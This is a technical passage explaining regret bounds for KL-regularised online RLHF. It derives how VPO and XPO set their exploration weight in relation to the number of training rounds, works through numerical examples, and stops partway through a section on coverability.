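# Regret bounds for KL-regularised RLHF: setting the exploration weight and handling an unknown training length

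## Online preference learning with a KL penalty, and how regret is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. A person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that was preferred. In offline RLHF, the developer collects all the comparisons before training. In online RLHF, the developer alternates between collecting comparisons and training, and the partly trained model writes the next responses to be compared.

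Online collection can reach responses that the starting model almost never writes, provided that the model tries them at some point. But an unfamiliar response may well be bad, and every label takes a labeller's time. Theorists treat this as a sequential decision problem over T rounds and measure an algorithm by its regret, the total quality lost by using policies other than the best one. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on that total. Many algorithms with such a bound add an exploration bonus to the training loss, and the bound then depends on the bonus's weight.

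### One round

A policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and runs for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes round t as follows.

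1. A prompt xₜ arrives from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. The current policy πₜ produces two responses to it.
3. A labeller marks one response as preferred, and the labelled pair joins the dataset D.
4. The algorithm refits on all the data so far, which gives the next policy πₜ₊₁.

Other papers keep this loop but change where the second response comes from. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) draws it from the reference policy, while the optimistic algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) draws it from the previous round's policy.

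Most of this theory treats a whole response as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the algorithm receives a context (the prompt), picks actions, and gets feedback only on the actions it picked. T therefore counts rounds of labelling and updating, not tokens. Experiments on real language models use few rounds with many comparisons in each. For example, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three rounds.

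### From labels to rewards

The proofs need a model of how labels arise, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes a true reward function r⋆(x, y), hidden from the algorithm, and sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ to

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A reward gap of 1/2 gives the better response a 62 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Larger gaps barely change the probability (a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent), so it is hard to estimate the exact size of a large gap from labels.

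To estimate the reward, the algorithm looks for the function r under which the observed labels were most probable. Writing y₊ for the preferred response in a pair and y₋ for the other, it minimises the negative log-likelihood

ℓ(r, D) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

with the sum running over all the pairs in D. A candidate r that gave the actual winner a 73 per cent chance adds 0.31 to this loss, and one that gave the winner 27 per cent adds 1.31. The theorems also assume that the true reward is among the candidates, a condition known as realisability.

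### The KL penalty and the policy that maximises it

Maximising an estimated reward without restraint leads to responses on which the estimate is wrong. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The regularised value of a policy is

J(π) = E[r⋆(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and the second is over prompts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β > 0 controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref. Some papers, including *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), write the same objective with η = 1/β.

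How much protection the penalty gives is debatable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward, and points to recent large training runs that succeed without the penalty. The penalty also gives the best policy an explicit formula, which is a separate reason to keep it in the regret theory.

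Take any reward function r and define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression for r into the penalised reward of an arbitrary policy π on prompt x. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

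E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π_r. So π_r is the unique best policy for the reward r, and its value on that prompt is β log Z(x). Any other policy's value is lower by β times its KL divergence from π_r.

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.03, even a reward advantage of 0.1 over another response multiplies the odds by about 28. Zhang and colleagues compare β values of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and 0.03 did best.

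Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses the rearranged formula to skip the reward model. A Bradley-Terry probability involves only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) drops out. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ(β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))).

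This is the same negative log-likelihood, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training the language model on this loss fits a reward and finds the best policy for that reward in one step.

### What comparisons cannot determine

The cancellation that makes DPO convenient also means that comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding the same amount c(x), which may differ between prompts, to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the reward differences unchanged, so the label probabilities and the likelihood also stay the same. For example, rewards of 1 and 0.5 give the same label probabilities as rewards of 101 and 100.5. The best policy doesn't change either, because the factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels.

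The shift does change the best achievable value, J⋆(r), which is the regularised value of π_r when r is taken as the reward. It raises J⋆(r) by the average of c(x) over prompts, which is 100 in the example. This is harmless for plain DPO, but an algorithm that favours reward functions with a high J⋆(r) could raise it indefinitely by adding constants, without learning anything about which response is better. Cen and colleagues prevent this by admitting only reward functions whose average is zero under a fixed "calibration" policy.

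### Regret

Let π⋆ be the policy with the highest regularised value under the true reward. The cumulative regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σₜ (J(π⋆) − J(πₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Each term in the regret sum is at least zero, so later rounds cannot offset the regret from a bad early round. When the two responses in a pair come from different policies, the definition of regret must specify which policy counts. Wang and colleagues count only the policy that generates the first response, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) likewise defines regret over the sequence of first policies. An algorithm may then choose the second response purely for the information it provides, without adding to the regret.

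Zhang and colleagues use a different measure, preference regret. This is the probability that a response from the best policy would beat the second response, minus the probability that the current policy's response does, so it is at most 1 per round. A bound on one kind of regret does not automatically give a bound of the same size on the other, because a large loss in reward is a small loss in probability where the Bradley-Terry curve is flat.

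An algorithm can achieve regret proportional to T without learning anything. If the regret in each round is at most B, the total over T rounds is at most B·T for any algorithm. A model that never updates has regret proportional to T because it incurs the same loss in every round. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general.

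An algorithm is learning if its regret grows more slowly than T. If the regret is at most C√T for a constant C, the average regret per round is at most C/√T, which tends to zero. At least one of the T policies must be as good as the average, so a developer who can pick out the best one (Xie and colleagues suggest using validation data) ends up with a policy within C/√T of optimal. T ≥ C²/ε² rounds are therefore enough to get within ε of optimal. With C = 1, an error of 0.1 takes 100 rounds, 0.05 takes 400 and 0.01 takes 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and because the number of rounds grows with C², a large constant can matter more in practice than the rate.

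Papers usually state such a bound as Õ(√T) "with probability at least 1 − δ". O(√T) means at most a constant times √T once T is large. The tilde also hides logarithmic factors, so √T · log T counts as Õ(√T). At T = 10,000 the logarithm is about 9, which is not negligible, but it grows so slowly that it barely affects the comparison between √T and T.

The bound holds in all but a fraction δ of possible runs, because prompts, responses and labels are all random and unlucky labels can mislead any algorithm. Choosing a smaller δ usually increases the bound only modestly, as δ tends to enter only through log(1/δ). Going from one failure in 20 to one in 2,000 raises that logarithm from 3.0 to 7.6.

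### Optimism, and the weight on the bonus

An algorithm can fit its data perfectly and still have linear regret if the data never include the best response. Xie and colleagues prove that sampling without a bonus can fail, using an example with one prompt and two responses. The better response has reward 1, the other has reward 1/2, and the reference policy rarely produces the better one. If it does so with probability 0.001 and β = 0.05, the closed-form rule gives the better response a probability of 96 per cent under the best policy, because its reward advantage multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The best regularised value is 0.657 and the reference policy's value is 0.5005, so using the reference policy adds 0.156 to the regret in every round.

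Suppose an algorithm starts with equal reward estimates for both responses. Its policy is then the reference policy, so both samples are the same response in 998 of every 1,000 rounds. A label on two identical responses carries no information, because every candidate reward gives it a probability of one half. The first informative pair takes about 500 rounds to appear on average, and by then the algorithm's regret is near 78.

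The standard remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward function that still fits the data. In the example, nothing yet rules out a high reward for the rare response, so an optimistic algorithm might assume a reward of 1 for it and 1/2 for the common one, and move to a policy that produces the rare response 96 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues give the usual justification, which is that the algorithm collects a high reward if its assumption is correct and soon learns from the labels if it is not. How soon it learns depends on how the pairs are sampled. If both responses are drawn from the new policy, about one pair in 12 contains two different responses. If the second is drawn from the reference policy, as Xie and colleagues do, 96 pairs in 100 do.

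Searching through all the reward functions that fit the data is impractical for a language model. The algorithms instead add a term to the training objective that pulls the fit towards favourable rewards. In the common form that Zhang and colleagues give, each new policy maximises

(log-likelihood of the labels under π) + α · (exploration bonus of π).

The number α is the exploration weight. At α = 0, the algorithm is DPO repeated on a growing dataset, and it explores only through the randomness of sampling. If α is very large, the bonus outweighs the labels, and the policy keeps favouring responses that have already lost. Cen and colleagues ran their algorithm on small simulated bandits and averaged the results over 50 runs. A suitable α gave slightly higher regret than fitting without a bonus over the first 100 rounds, but lower regret in the long run.

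The extra regret from early exploration is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to make up for it, so the choice of α depends on T. Zhang and colleagues set α = √T in their theorem. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different weights, the win rate on held-out prompts was 74.1 per cent at √T, 72.2 per cent at a tenth of that weight and 72.4 per cent at double. The differences are modest, but larger than the variation of about half a point that they report for the method's win rate. Setting α = √T requires the developer to know T before the first label comes in, but a labelling budget may grow or run out early. How large should the exploration weight be, and can a developer set it without knowing T?

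## Value-incentivized preference optimization: an exploration weight that grows as the square root of T

Cen and colleagues prove that a developer who knows the training length T can get regret of order √T by setting the exploration weight proportional to √T. Their algorithm, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), runs DPO on a growing dataset and adds one term to the loss. The proof is short and shows why the weight must depend on T.

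### The loss and its policy form

VPO judges a candidate reward function r both by how well it fits the labels and by how much value it promises. In round t it selects

r_t = the r that minimises ℓ(r, Dₜ₋₁) − α · J⋆(r).

Here ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the labels in Dₜ₋₁, the pairs from the first t − 1 rounds, and J⋆(r) is the best achievable value under r. The policy πₜ for round t is the closed-form best policy for r_t. Because of the minus sign, a higher J⋆(r) lowers the loss. With a plus sign, the formula becomes Cen and colleagues' offline algorithm, which penalises a high J⋆(r) because no new labels will arrive to correct an overestimate.

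To keep added constants from inflating J⋆(r), VPO considers only reward functions whose average is zero under the calibration policy π_cal. Computing J⋆(r) still seems to require solving for the best policy of every candidate. The closed form avoids this. The best value on a prompt is β log Z(x), and for every response y

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The left side does not depend on y, so the right side has the same average under any distribution of responses. Under π_cal the reward averages to zero, which leaves

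J⋆(r) = −β · E[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_cal.

Only policies appear on the right. VPO can therefore skip the reward model, as DPO does, and train the language model directly by minimising

L_DPO(π) + αβ · E[log π(y|x)], again with y drawn from π_cal.

This version omits log π_ref, as Chi and colleagues do in their tutorial, because that term is the same for every π. The developer draws some responses from the calibration policy and adds a penalty when the model gives them high probability. If π_cal is the reference policy, J⋆(r) equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), so J⋆(r) is high exactly when the best policy for r is far from the reference. Cen and colleagues note that several algorithms from the same period, including that of Xie and colleagues, amount to other choices of π_cal. It is disputed whether the penalty makes a real language model explore, but the regret theorem holds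 either way.

### A weight that is too large, and one that is too small

In the earlier example with two responses, the reference policy gives the rare response a probability of 0.001, and β is 0.05. Suppose only two reward functions are possible, one in which the rare response is better than the common one by 1/2 and one in which it is worse by 1/2. After centring under the reference policy, J⋆ is 0.1563 if the rare response is better and 0.0005 if it is worse. Before the first informative label, both functions fit equally well, so any positive α makes VPO select the one in which the rare response is better, and the resulting policy produces that response 96 per cent of the time.

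Each informative label then shifts the difference in fit between the two functions by exactly 1/2. VPO abandons the rare response once its losses exceed its wins by n, where n/2 > 0.156α. This takes four net losses at α = 10 and 32 at α = 100.

If the rare response really is worse, it loses 62 of every 100 comparisons. Reaching 32 net losses then takes, on average, about 131 pairs that contain two different responses. Only one pair in 12 does, so this takes nearly 1,600 rounds. Each round adds 0.80 to the regret, partly because of the worse response and partly because of the large KL divergence, for a total of about 1,260. At α = 10 the same mistake adds about 160. The regret from this mistake grows roughly in proportion to α.

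If the rare response is better, VPO starts with the right assumption, and only unlucky labels can make it abandon that assumption. It gives up if net losses ever reach n, which happens with probability e^(−n/2). This is 61 per cent at α = 1, 14 per cent at α = 10 and about one in nine million at α = 100. After giving up, the model almost never produces the rare response again, so no informative label arrives to correct it. The regret then grows by 0.157 in every remaining round, or about 1,570 over 10,000 rounds.

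### Splitting the regret

The same two kinds of mistake organise the general proof. Write J(r, π) for the regularised value of π when r is taken as the reward. The value that r_t promises is J⋆(r_t) = J(r_t, πₜ), because πₜ is the best policy for r_t. Adding and subtracting this number in each round splits the regret into two sums:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [J⋆(r⋆) − J⋆(r_t)] + Σₜ [J(r_t, πₜ) − J(r⋆, πₜ)].

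The shortfall, J⋆(r⋆) − J⋆(r_t), is the amount by which the best value estimated under r_t falls below the best achievable value. The overestimate, J(r_t, πₜ) − J(r⋆, πₜ), is the amount by which the estimated value of πₜ exceeds its true value. In the example, abandoning a good response creates a shortfall, and pursuing a bad one creates an overestimate.

### Bounding the shortfall

Since r_t minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of the true reward:

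ℓ(r_t, Dₜ₋₁) − αJ⋆(r_t) ≤ ℓ(r⋆, Dₜ₋₁) − αJ⋆(r⋆).

Rearranging gives

J⋆(r⋆) − J⋆(r_t) ≤ (1/α) · [ℓ(r⋆, Dₜ₋₁) − ℓ(r_t, Dₜ₋₁)].

So r_t can underestimate the optimal value only if it fits the labels better than the true reward function does. A wrong reward function can fit better only by chance, and the next step bounds how much better.

The proof measures disagreement by the squared Hellinger distance. If the true reward gives the first response a probability p of winning and the candidate gives it q, the squared distance is

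H² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1−p)(1−q)).

It is zero when p = q. For win probabilities of 62 and 38 per cent, as in the example, it is 0.030.

Consider the square root of a candidate's likelihood divided by the square root of the truth's. A new label multiplies this ratio by √(q/p) with probability p, and by √((1−q)/(1−p)) otherwise. The average multiplier is √(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)), which is 1 − H². The ratio therefore tends to shrink on every pair where the candidate disagrees with the truth. A version of Markov's inequality that covers all rounds at once then limits the upward fluctuations. The chance that the ratio ever exceeds the product of its average multipliers by a factor of |R|/δ is at most δ/|R|, where |R| is the number of candidates. Adding these chances over all the candidates gives a total failure probability of at most δ. Taking logarithms and doubling,

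ℓ(r⋆, Dₜ₋₁) − ℓ(r_t, Dₜ₋₁) ≤ 2L − 2 · Σ H²ₛ(r_t), summed over s < t, where L = log(|R|/δ).

H²ₛ(r_t) is the average squared distance between r_t and the truth on pairs drawn from the earlier policy πₛ. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, L is 9.9.

Let E stand for the sum of H²ₛ(r_t) over all rounds t and all earlier rounds s. Adding up the T rounds gives

total shortfall ≤ (2/α) · (TL − E).

The factor T appears because the proof allows r_t to fall short by up to 2L/α by chance in every round. For the two-candidate example with δ = 0.01, L is 5.3, and the inequality rules out a shortfall of 0.156 once α exceeds 68. The direct calculation shows that an α of about 29 is enough, so the general argument overstates the required α here by a little more than a factor of two.

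### Bounding the overestimate

The KL penalty is the same in J(r_t, πₜ) and J(r⋆, πₜ), so their difference is the average of r_t − r⋆ over responses from πₜ. The labels collected so far are for responses from earlier policies, so they limit this average only if the errors of r_t on those responses are informative about its errors on responses from πₜ.

Cen and colleagues derive this link from a linear model. They assume that each prompt-response pair has d known numerical features, forming a vector φ(x, y) of length at most 1, and that every candidate reward is a weighted sum of these features with a weight vector of length at most C. A reward function's average error on a policy then depends only on the policy's average feature vector. If that vector is close to a combination of earlier ones, a reward function that was accurate on the earlier policies will also be accurate on the new one.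 A large error therefore requires a vector that points in a new direction, which can happen only a limited number of times in d dimensions.

The elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool from linear bandits, makes the last point precise. It gives each round a novelty score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to at most d(ε), which is about 2d times a logarithm of T. The constant ε > 0 keeps the scores well defined before any data have arrived. For example, if there is one feature, equal to 1 in every round, and ε = 1, then the score in round t is 1/t, and the scores over 10,000 rounds add up to only 9.8.

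Let S be the sum, over all rounds t and all earlier rounds s, of the squared average error of r_t on πₛ. For rounds with a score below 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the total overestimate to

√(d(ε) · S) + √(d(ε)εT).

At most d(ε) rounds have a score of 1, and each contributes at most 2C, so together they contribute at most 2Cd(ε). Cen and colleagues write this bound as Cd(ε), but the missing factor of two does not affect the choice of α.

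To combine S with the shortfall bound, the proof needs it outside the square root. Young's inequality does this at the price of a free parameter μ > 0:

√(d(ε) · S) ≤ d(ε)/(2μ) + μS/2.

S still measures errors in reward, whereas E measures errors in predicted labels. Labels reveal only reward differences, and here the centring helps a second time. Both r_t and r⋆ average zero under π_cal. The average error of r_t on πₛ therefore equals its average error on the gap between a response from πₛ and one from π_cal. Errors on such gaps show up in the labels, although faintly where the Bradley-Terry curve is flat, and the labelled pairs came from πₛ alone without any response from π_cal. The conversion factor G covers both losses, so that

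(average error of r_t on πₛ)² ≤ 2G · H²ₛ(r_t).

G grows exponentially in both C and 1/β. With this conversion, μS/2 is at most μGE, and

total overestimate ≤ d(ε)/(2μ) + μGE + √(d(ε)εT) + Cd(ε).

### Adding the two bounds

The shortfall bound contains −2E/α and the overestimate bound contains +μGE. These terms sum to zero or less whenever αμG ≤ 2, so E can be dropped from the combined bound. This works because a reward function with large errors on past pairs, which could badly overestimate the current policy, also fits the labels badly. VPO would have chosen it only if its predicted value were high enough to make up for the poor fit, which would create a surplus instead of a shortfall.

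What is left is equation 53 in Cen and colleagues' appendix:

Regret(T) ≤ 2TL/α + d(ε)/(2μ) + √(d(ε)εT) + Cd(ε), provided that αμG ≤ 2.

A larger μ makes the bound smaller, so the best choice is the largest one that satisfies the condition, μ = 2/(αG). Cen and colleagues set ε = 1. Writing d for d(1), the bound becomes

Regret(T) ≤ 2TL/α + αGd/4 + √(dT) + Cd.

When α is fixed, 2TL/α grows linearly in T, √(dT) grows as √T, and αGd/4 and Cd are constant apart from the logarithm inside d. The √(dT) term comes from the choice of ε and does not depend on α. Setting ε = 1/T would reduce it to √d(ε) and roughly double the logarithm in the other terms.

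### The best weight and the cost of missing it

Only 2TL/α and αGd/4 depend on the weight. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

α = √(8TL/(Gd)), where the sum is √(2TLGd).

Both terms are now proportional to √T. The linear term is still there, but dividing T by a weight of order √T leaves √T.

For example, if T = 10,000, L = 10 and Gd = 40, the sum is 200,000/α + 10α. Real values of G are much larger, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.

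| Exploration weight α | 2TL/α | αGd/4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
| 71 | 2,828 | 707 | 3,536 |
| 141 | 1,414 | 1,414 | 2,828 |
| 283 | 707 | 2,828 | 3,536 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,200 |

A weight that is c times the best one multiplies the sum by (c + 1/c)/2. An error of a factor of two in either direction therefore raises the sum by 25 per cent, and an error of a factor of ten multiplies it by about five. So a rough guess at the constants does little harm, but a guess that is wrong by orders of magnitude makes the guarantee useless. If the regret in each round is at most 1, the total can't exceed 10,000, and the bounds at α = 10 and α = 1,000 are both worse than that trivial limit. Even the tuned bound √(2TLGd) is below T only when T is greater than 2LGd, which is 800 here.

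Setting α to 141 suits only a run of 10,000 rounds. If α stays at that value, the linear term adds 0.14 to the bound in every round, however long training continues.

The weight in Cen and colleagues' theorem differs slightly from this optimum. They set

α = exp(−2C − C/β) · √(T/(κ · min{d log T, T})),

where d is again the number of features and κ is the largest value of π_cal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The regret is then Õ(exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT)). In the notation above, this weight is about √(T/(Gd)), and L is missing. Omitting L leaves the growth in T unchanged but makes the constant worse. In the example the weight would be 16 and the sum 12,807, which is 4.5 times the minimum.

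L also affects how the bound depends on d. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate rewards, and for the general case Cen and colleagues refer to a covering argument, which replaces an infinite set with a fine grid. The number of points in a grid over d-dimensional weight vectors is exponential in d, so L grows in proportion to d. The tuned sum √(2TLGd) is then of order d√(GT), and setting the weight without L gives d^(3/2) · √(GT). The factor √d in the theorem is therefore accurate only when log |R| is small enough to count as a logarithmic factor.

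### Several comparisons per round

Cen and colleagues remark that if each round collects M comparisons instead of one, the regret bound shrinks by a factor of √M and α should grow by a factor of √M. The proof above shows why. With M labels per round, a wrong reward function is penalised M times as heavily for its past errors, so the shortfall bound contains −2ME/α. The condition for cancelling E relaxes to αμG ≤ 2M, and the part of the bound that depends on α becomes

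2TL/α + αGd/(4M).

Its minimum is √(2TLGd/M), at α = √(8TLM/(Gd)). The best weight and the average regret per round now depend on T and M only through the product TM, the total number of labels. In the example, the best weight is 141 for both 100 rounds of 100 comparisons and 10,000 rounds of one comparison, and in both cases these two terms contribute at most 0.28 to the average regret per round.

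The saving does not extend to Cd. That term covers the rounds in which the policy moves in a new direction, and such a round can have high regret no matter how many labels it collects. With three rounds, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, d(ε) is capped at three, and Cd(ε) alone allows for the worst possible regret in every round. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee in that case, whatever the batch size or weight.

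### Where the argument comes from

The idea of biasing an estimate towards high rewards is more than forty years old. Control theorists in the 1970s studied systems with unknown dynamics, and the natural method was to estimate the dynamics by maximum likelihood and act as if the estimate were correct. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) explains how this fails. Once the estimate settles down, the controller keeps applying the actions that look best under it, and the estimate predicts the results of those actions correctly. The estimated optimal reward therefore equals the reward the controller receives, which cannot exceed the true optimum. It can easily be lower, because the controller does not test the estimate's predictions about other actions. In the terms of the VPO proof, the data automatically correct an overestimate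 but may never correct a shortfall.

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, countered this by adding a multiple α(t) of the promised reward to the log-likelihood. The multiple must grow without limit, so that a reward function with a lower promised reward is not selected because of a bounded advantage in fit. It must also grow more slowly than t, so that the data eventually outweigh the bias. They proved that the long-run average reward is optimal under these conditions. This result implies only that regret grows more slowly than T, and it holds for many choices of α(t).

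Finite-time bounds came much later. For linear bandits with directly observed rewards, Hung and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as VPO's. With a constant weight α, the bound includes terms of order (Td log T)/α and αd log T. They let the weight grow as √t and obtain regret of order √T log T.

*Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (Liu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) shows that a much smaller weight can be enough for bandits with a finite number of separate options. A weight of order log t gives regret of order log T, provided that its constant is at least a certain multiple of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best option and the next best. In the two-response example, the chance of wrongly abandoning the better response is at most e^(−0.156α), so a weight of a few times log T would likewise keep the expected loss small. But the smaller the gap, the larger the weight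 has to be, and at a gap of 1/√T it has to be of order √T log T. Still smaller gaps hardly matter, since choosing the worse option in all T rounds would then give regret below √T. A developer who doesn't know the gap therefore needs a weight near √T.

The direct model for VPO's proof is the work of Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*. They consider tasks with several steps, such as controlling a simulated robot, and run K episodes of H steps each. Before every episode, their algorithm picks the hypothesis that maximises

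(value promised by the hypothesis) − η · (its loss on past data).

Since η multiplies the loss, it corresponds to 1/α. Their proof splits the regret into the same shortfall and overestimate, cancels the same kind of past error, and ends with one term proportional to ηK and another proportional to 1/η. It replaces the linear features and the elliptical potential lemma with the assumption that the task has a low "generalized eluder coefficient", meaning that small errors on past data limit the overestimate. Their formula for η includes the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which VPO's stated weight omits. Cen and colleagues had to add the treatment of comparisons, which introduces the centring and G.

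Liu, Lu and colleagues also explain the appeal of a fixed weight. Earlier optimistic algorithms searched for the highest predicted value among all hypotheses whose loss was below a threshold. A penalty can replace the threshold, but the right penalty weight then depends on the data, and finding it takes an inner loop of optimisation in every episode. Fixing the weight in advance turns the problem into a single unconstrained maximisation that suits neural networks. But the developer must then choose the weight before seeing any data, using a formula that contains the number of episodes.

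Papers differ in what the weight multiplies, so the same rule can have a weight that grows as √T in one paper and shrinks as 1/√T in another. *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (2025) extends value-incentivised exploration to general reinforcement learning and obtains a bound with one part proportional to αT and another proportional to 1/α. Its α is of order 1/√T because it multiplies the loss instead of the bonus. The weight also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. The VPO loss sums over all the pairs collected so far, but training code often averages over them, which makes the equivalent weight α divided by the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, a weight of 141 becomes 0.014.

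To use the tuned formula, a developer would need values for L, G and d as well as T. The theorem gives an upper bound for G, but it is usually far too large to produce a sensible weight. In their language-model experiments, Cen and colleagues simply tried α = 0.01 and α = 0.1. They describe finding rules that adapt α without prior information as an important direction for future work.

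## Exploratory preference optimization and its extension to preference games: weights that shrink with T

Xie and colleagues also prove a √T regret bound for an algorithm that is almost the same as VPO, but the exploration weight in their theorem is proportional to 1/√T, while VPO's is proportional to √T. A developer who copied the weight from one paper into code for the other would be wrong by a factor of about T. The two theorems are consistent because the two bonuses add up log-probabilities in different ways.

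### The XPO loss

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) collects one labelled pair per round. In round t the current policy πₜ writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, ỹₜ. The next policy minimises

L_DPO(π) + α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, t,

over a set Π of policies that the model can represent. The added term is VPO's penalty with the reference policy as the calibration policy. It applies whether the reference response won or lost, and XPO sums it over sampled responses where VPO takes an average and multiplies it by β.

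XPO draws the second response from the reference policy because, as Xie and colleagues note, drawing both from πₜ can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. The proof also avoids the part of VPO's conversion factor G that is exponential in 1/β, because XPO compares each new response with one from the same policy that defines its bonus. Another fixed policy could replace the reference policy. In Xie and colleagues' general version of the algorithm, a sampler that changes from round to round may need t fresh responses in round t to compute the bonus, but those responses need no labels.

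The regret counts only πₜ. If it also counted the reference responses, XPO would have linear regret, because half of its samples come from a policy that never improves.

### Log-probabilities as reward estimates, token by token

Cen and colleagues treat a whole response as one action. The XPO proof also works token by token. Let s be a prompt together with the tokens written so far, and let V⋆(s) be the best regularised value still attainable from s. Let Q⋆(s, a) be the best value attainable if the next token is a. The best policy picks each token by the familiar exponential rule, with Q⋆ in place of the reward, which rearranges to

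β log(π⋆(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s).

Appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text s′, so Q⋆(s, a) is the reward for that token plus V⋆(s′). When these equations are added up over a response, the value of each partial response appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is the whole-response formula behind DPO, with V⋆(x) for β log Z(x):

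β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r⋆(x, y) − V⋆(x).

Any other policy of the same exponential form has some function f in place of Q⋆. Its log-ratio contains an extra error for each token, called the Bellman error. This is the difference between f(s, a) and the sum of the token's reward and the value that f implies for s′. The DPO loss compares log-ratios with labels, so minimising it implicitly reduces these errors and moves f towards Q⋆. Xie and colleagues call this implicit Q⋆-approximation.

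The cancellation fails if the next state is random, as when a user replies between two turns of the model. Q⋆ then averages over possible replies, while the next value in the sum belongs to the reply that arrived. The theorem therefore covers only problems in which the prompt is random and the model's own tokens determine everything after it.

### Splitting the regret with log-probabilities

The central step of the proof is Lemma 3.1. For any policy π and any comparison policy ν,

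J(π⋆) − J(π) = {E_ν[β log π] − E_ν[β log π⋆]} + {E_π[β log(π/π_ref) − r⋆] − E_ν[β log(π/π_ref) − r⋆]}.

The lemma follows from the definition of J(π) as minus the average of β log(π/π_ref) − r⋆ over responses from π. For π⋆, β log(π⋆/π_ref) − r⋆ equals −V⋆(x) for every response, so J(π⋆) is minus the average of this expression under any ν. Subtracting J(π) from J(π⋆), then adding and subtracting E_ν[β log π], gives the lemma.

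XPO uses it with ν = π_ref. The first pair of braces contains the optimism pair, which is positive when π gives the reference responses higher log-probability than π⋆ does. Such a policy has not moved far enough from the reference. The second contains the prediction-error pair, which measures how far β log(π/π_ref), taken as the policy's reward estimate, overstates the advantage of the policy's responses over reference responses. When rewards are centred under π_ref, the optimism pair equals the shortfall from the VPO proof and the prediction-error pair equals the overestimate.

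The two-response example, with β = 0.05 and a reference probability of 0.001 for the rare response, shows both kinds of mistake.

- The rare response is better by 1/2, and the model stays at the reference policy. The optimism pair is 0.156. The prediction-error pair is zero because π and ν are the same policy.
- The rare response is worse by 1/2, but the model produces it 96 per cent of the time. The prediction-error pair is 0.956 and the optimism pair is −0.156, for a total of 0.80 per round.

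### Coverability

VPO's proof needed linear features to show that past data limit errors on new responses. XPO's proof replaces them with coverability, which is a property of the policy class:

C_cov = the smallest possible value, over distributions q, of the largest ratio π(y|x)/q(y|x) for any policy π in Π and any response y.

The algorithm does not need q as an input. For a single prompt, the coefficient is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives to each response. No q can give a smaller bound on the ratio, because if every ratio is at most C, these highest probabilities sum to at most C. A q proportional to them attains the bound.

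In the two-response example, let Π contain the reference policy and the best policy for each of the two candidate rewards. The highest probability that any policy in Π assigns is 0.96 for the rare response and almost 1 for the common one, so C_cov is about 1.96. Using the reference policy as q instead gives a ratio of 0.957/0.001 = 957 for the rare response. A guarantee that relies on the reference policy's coverage depends on 957 rather than 1.96.

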